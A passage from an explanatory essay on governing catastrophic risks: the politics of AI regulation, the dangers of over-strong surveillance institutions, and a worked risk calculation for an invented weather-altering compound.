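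The next reply, *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, points out that many LessWrong users admired Yudkowsky's proposal but regarded electoral politics as pointless, and asks how they expect governments to adopt it without a political movement behind it. This is a fair question for anyone who puts global authority first, because a world body would need the consent of national governments, which answer to voters or party leaders. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* is more hopeful, arguing that people who call AI law impossible are usually thinking only of the United States. The European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have passed laws on AI. Although these laws prove that governments can regulate AI, they are much weaker than the treaty Yudkowsky wants and don't prove that governments would agree to stop developing it.

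### The danger of institutions that are too strong

An authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could itself become a catastrophe, as Bostrom concedes about the surveillance he describes for a vulnerable world. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of research on existential risk, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that a small and unrepresentative group of scholars has defined the dangers and then proposed remedies that would give a few people enormous power. They would rather let a broader public decide which technologies to develop at all than accept every invention and monitor everyone who might misuse it.

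In a 2018 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson compared a world government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies if it ever turns suicidal. To live to 83, that person needs a thousand safe months in a row. Separate countries can make terrible decisions too, but some of the others will usually survive them. Bryan Caplan, another economist, had argued in 2008 that past totalitarian states weakened partly because their people could see freer and richer countries abroad. A world state would remove that comparison. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admitted this was guesswork.

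Surveillance powers also spread beyond their original purpose. In 2000 Britain gave public bodies wide powers under a law that ministers defended as a tool against terrorism and serious crime. In 2008 Poole Borough Council used the law to follow a family for three weeks to find out whether they lived in a school's catchment area. Surveillance of citizens also does not restrain the government that carries it out. The Soviet police state helped to hide the country's biological weapons programme.

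A strong institution can also do harm through honest mistakes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. Officials in Japan were already warning people to avoid crowded and badly ventilated rooms, which they could do because the organisation's advice was not binding. If the organisation had been able to impose one policy everywhere, the mistake would have done more damage and taken longer to notice, because no country would have shown that another approach worked.

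Defenders of stronger institutions reply that extinction is even more permanent than tyranny, since a dictatorship might fall. They add that the risk of abuse depends partly on design. In Bostrom's sketch, software and human supervisors watch the officials who watch the recordings, and an agency with one narrow task would be less useful to a dictator than a general security service. Under Cremer and Kemp's alternative, a public decision not to develop a technology would still need enforcement. That is fairly easy if the technology takes a billion-dollar laboratory, but if a student could develop it at home, enforcement would require much of the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp want to avoid.

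Better design lowers the risk of abuse without removing it, so it matters how long the powers last. Suppose a technology carries a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe, and monitoring cuts this to 0.1% but adds a 0.3% yearly risk of a dictatorship that nobody can remove. If the danger lasts for a century, monitoring lowers the chance of either disaster from 39% to 33%. If the danger passes after twenty years, the chance is 10% without monitoring, 8% if monitoring ends when the danger does, and 27% if monitoring continues for the full century. A legislature can write an expiry date into the law, but it may struggle to enforce that date against an agency that has files on legislators.

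### Choosing a rule for one invented technology

Which of these arguments is stronger depends on the technology. Imagine a compound that farmers release by the gram to prevent hail. A tonne of it, released at high altitude, would stop the monsoon rains across Asia for several years and starve hundreds of millions of people. Making the compound requires a special catalyst that only four plants, in three countries, can produce.

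A regulator should look first for something scarce that every dangerous use requires. Here that is the catalyst, so the three governments could license the four plants, limit how much each customer may buy and station inspectors at the gates. This would need perhaps a few dozen staff and the consent of all three governments. Even a country with weak courts could manage it, and nobody would have to watch the farmers.

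Suppose the yearly risk without a rule is 1%, with 95% of it coming from the plants and the rest from catalyst already in circulation. If compliance is 98%, and the limits stop 90% of attempts to collect a dangerous amount, the rule removes about 84% of the risk (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.9) and leaves 0.16% a year. Broad monitoring of everyone who handles the compound might reduce that to 0.05%. But if monitoring on that scale carried a 0.2% yearly risk of an equally terrible abuse of power, the total would rise to 0.25%, so the governments should not extend controls beyond the four plants.

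The general test is whether

m + a < n

where *n* is the yearly risk that remains under the narrow rule, *m* is the risk that remains under broad monitoring, and *a* is the risk that monitoring itself creates. Someone who considers a lasting dictatorship only half as bad as the famine should halve *a*.

Now suppose a chemist publishes a way to make the catalyst in a kitchen. More people could then cause the famine, so the risk without any rule rises to 3% a year, and the four plants account for only a tenth of it. Licensing them works as well as before but leaves the yearly risk at about 2.7%. If monitoring could reduce this to 0.8%, adding the 0.2% risk of abuse would bring the total to 1%. On these figures, only broad monitoring would greatly reduce the risk, and it would be worth having unless the yearly risk of abuse exceeded 1.9%.

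That conclusion depends heavily on the quality of the institutions. If monitoring worked in only half the world, it would leave a risk of about 1.75% instead of 0.8%. If the monitoring agencies were also corrupt or unaccountable, the risk of abuse might be 1% instead of 0.2%. The total would then be 2.75%, slightly worse than the narrow rule alone. Weak institutions matter little when inspectors have only four plants to visit, but they can make broad monitoring do more harm than good.

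Before accepting broad monitoring, the governments should look for another step in the attack that requires something scarce. Releasing a tonne of the compound at high altitude, for example, takes a large aircraft, and aviation authorities already license those. The governments could also make an attack less deadly by storing enough grain to feed the region through several failed harvests, which requires money and warehouses but no surveillance.

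Whether rules or institutions should come first therefore changes over time. The governments should license the plants immediately, because licensing needs little capacity. If chemists expect kitchen production within ten years, and courts and auditors that could control a monitoring agency would take fifteen years to build, the governments have to start building them when they introduce the licences. They would then have to rely on the grain stores for the five years between the start of kitchen production and the completion of those institutions.
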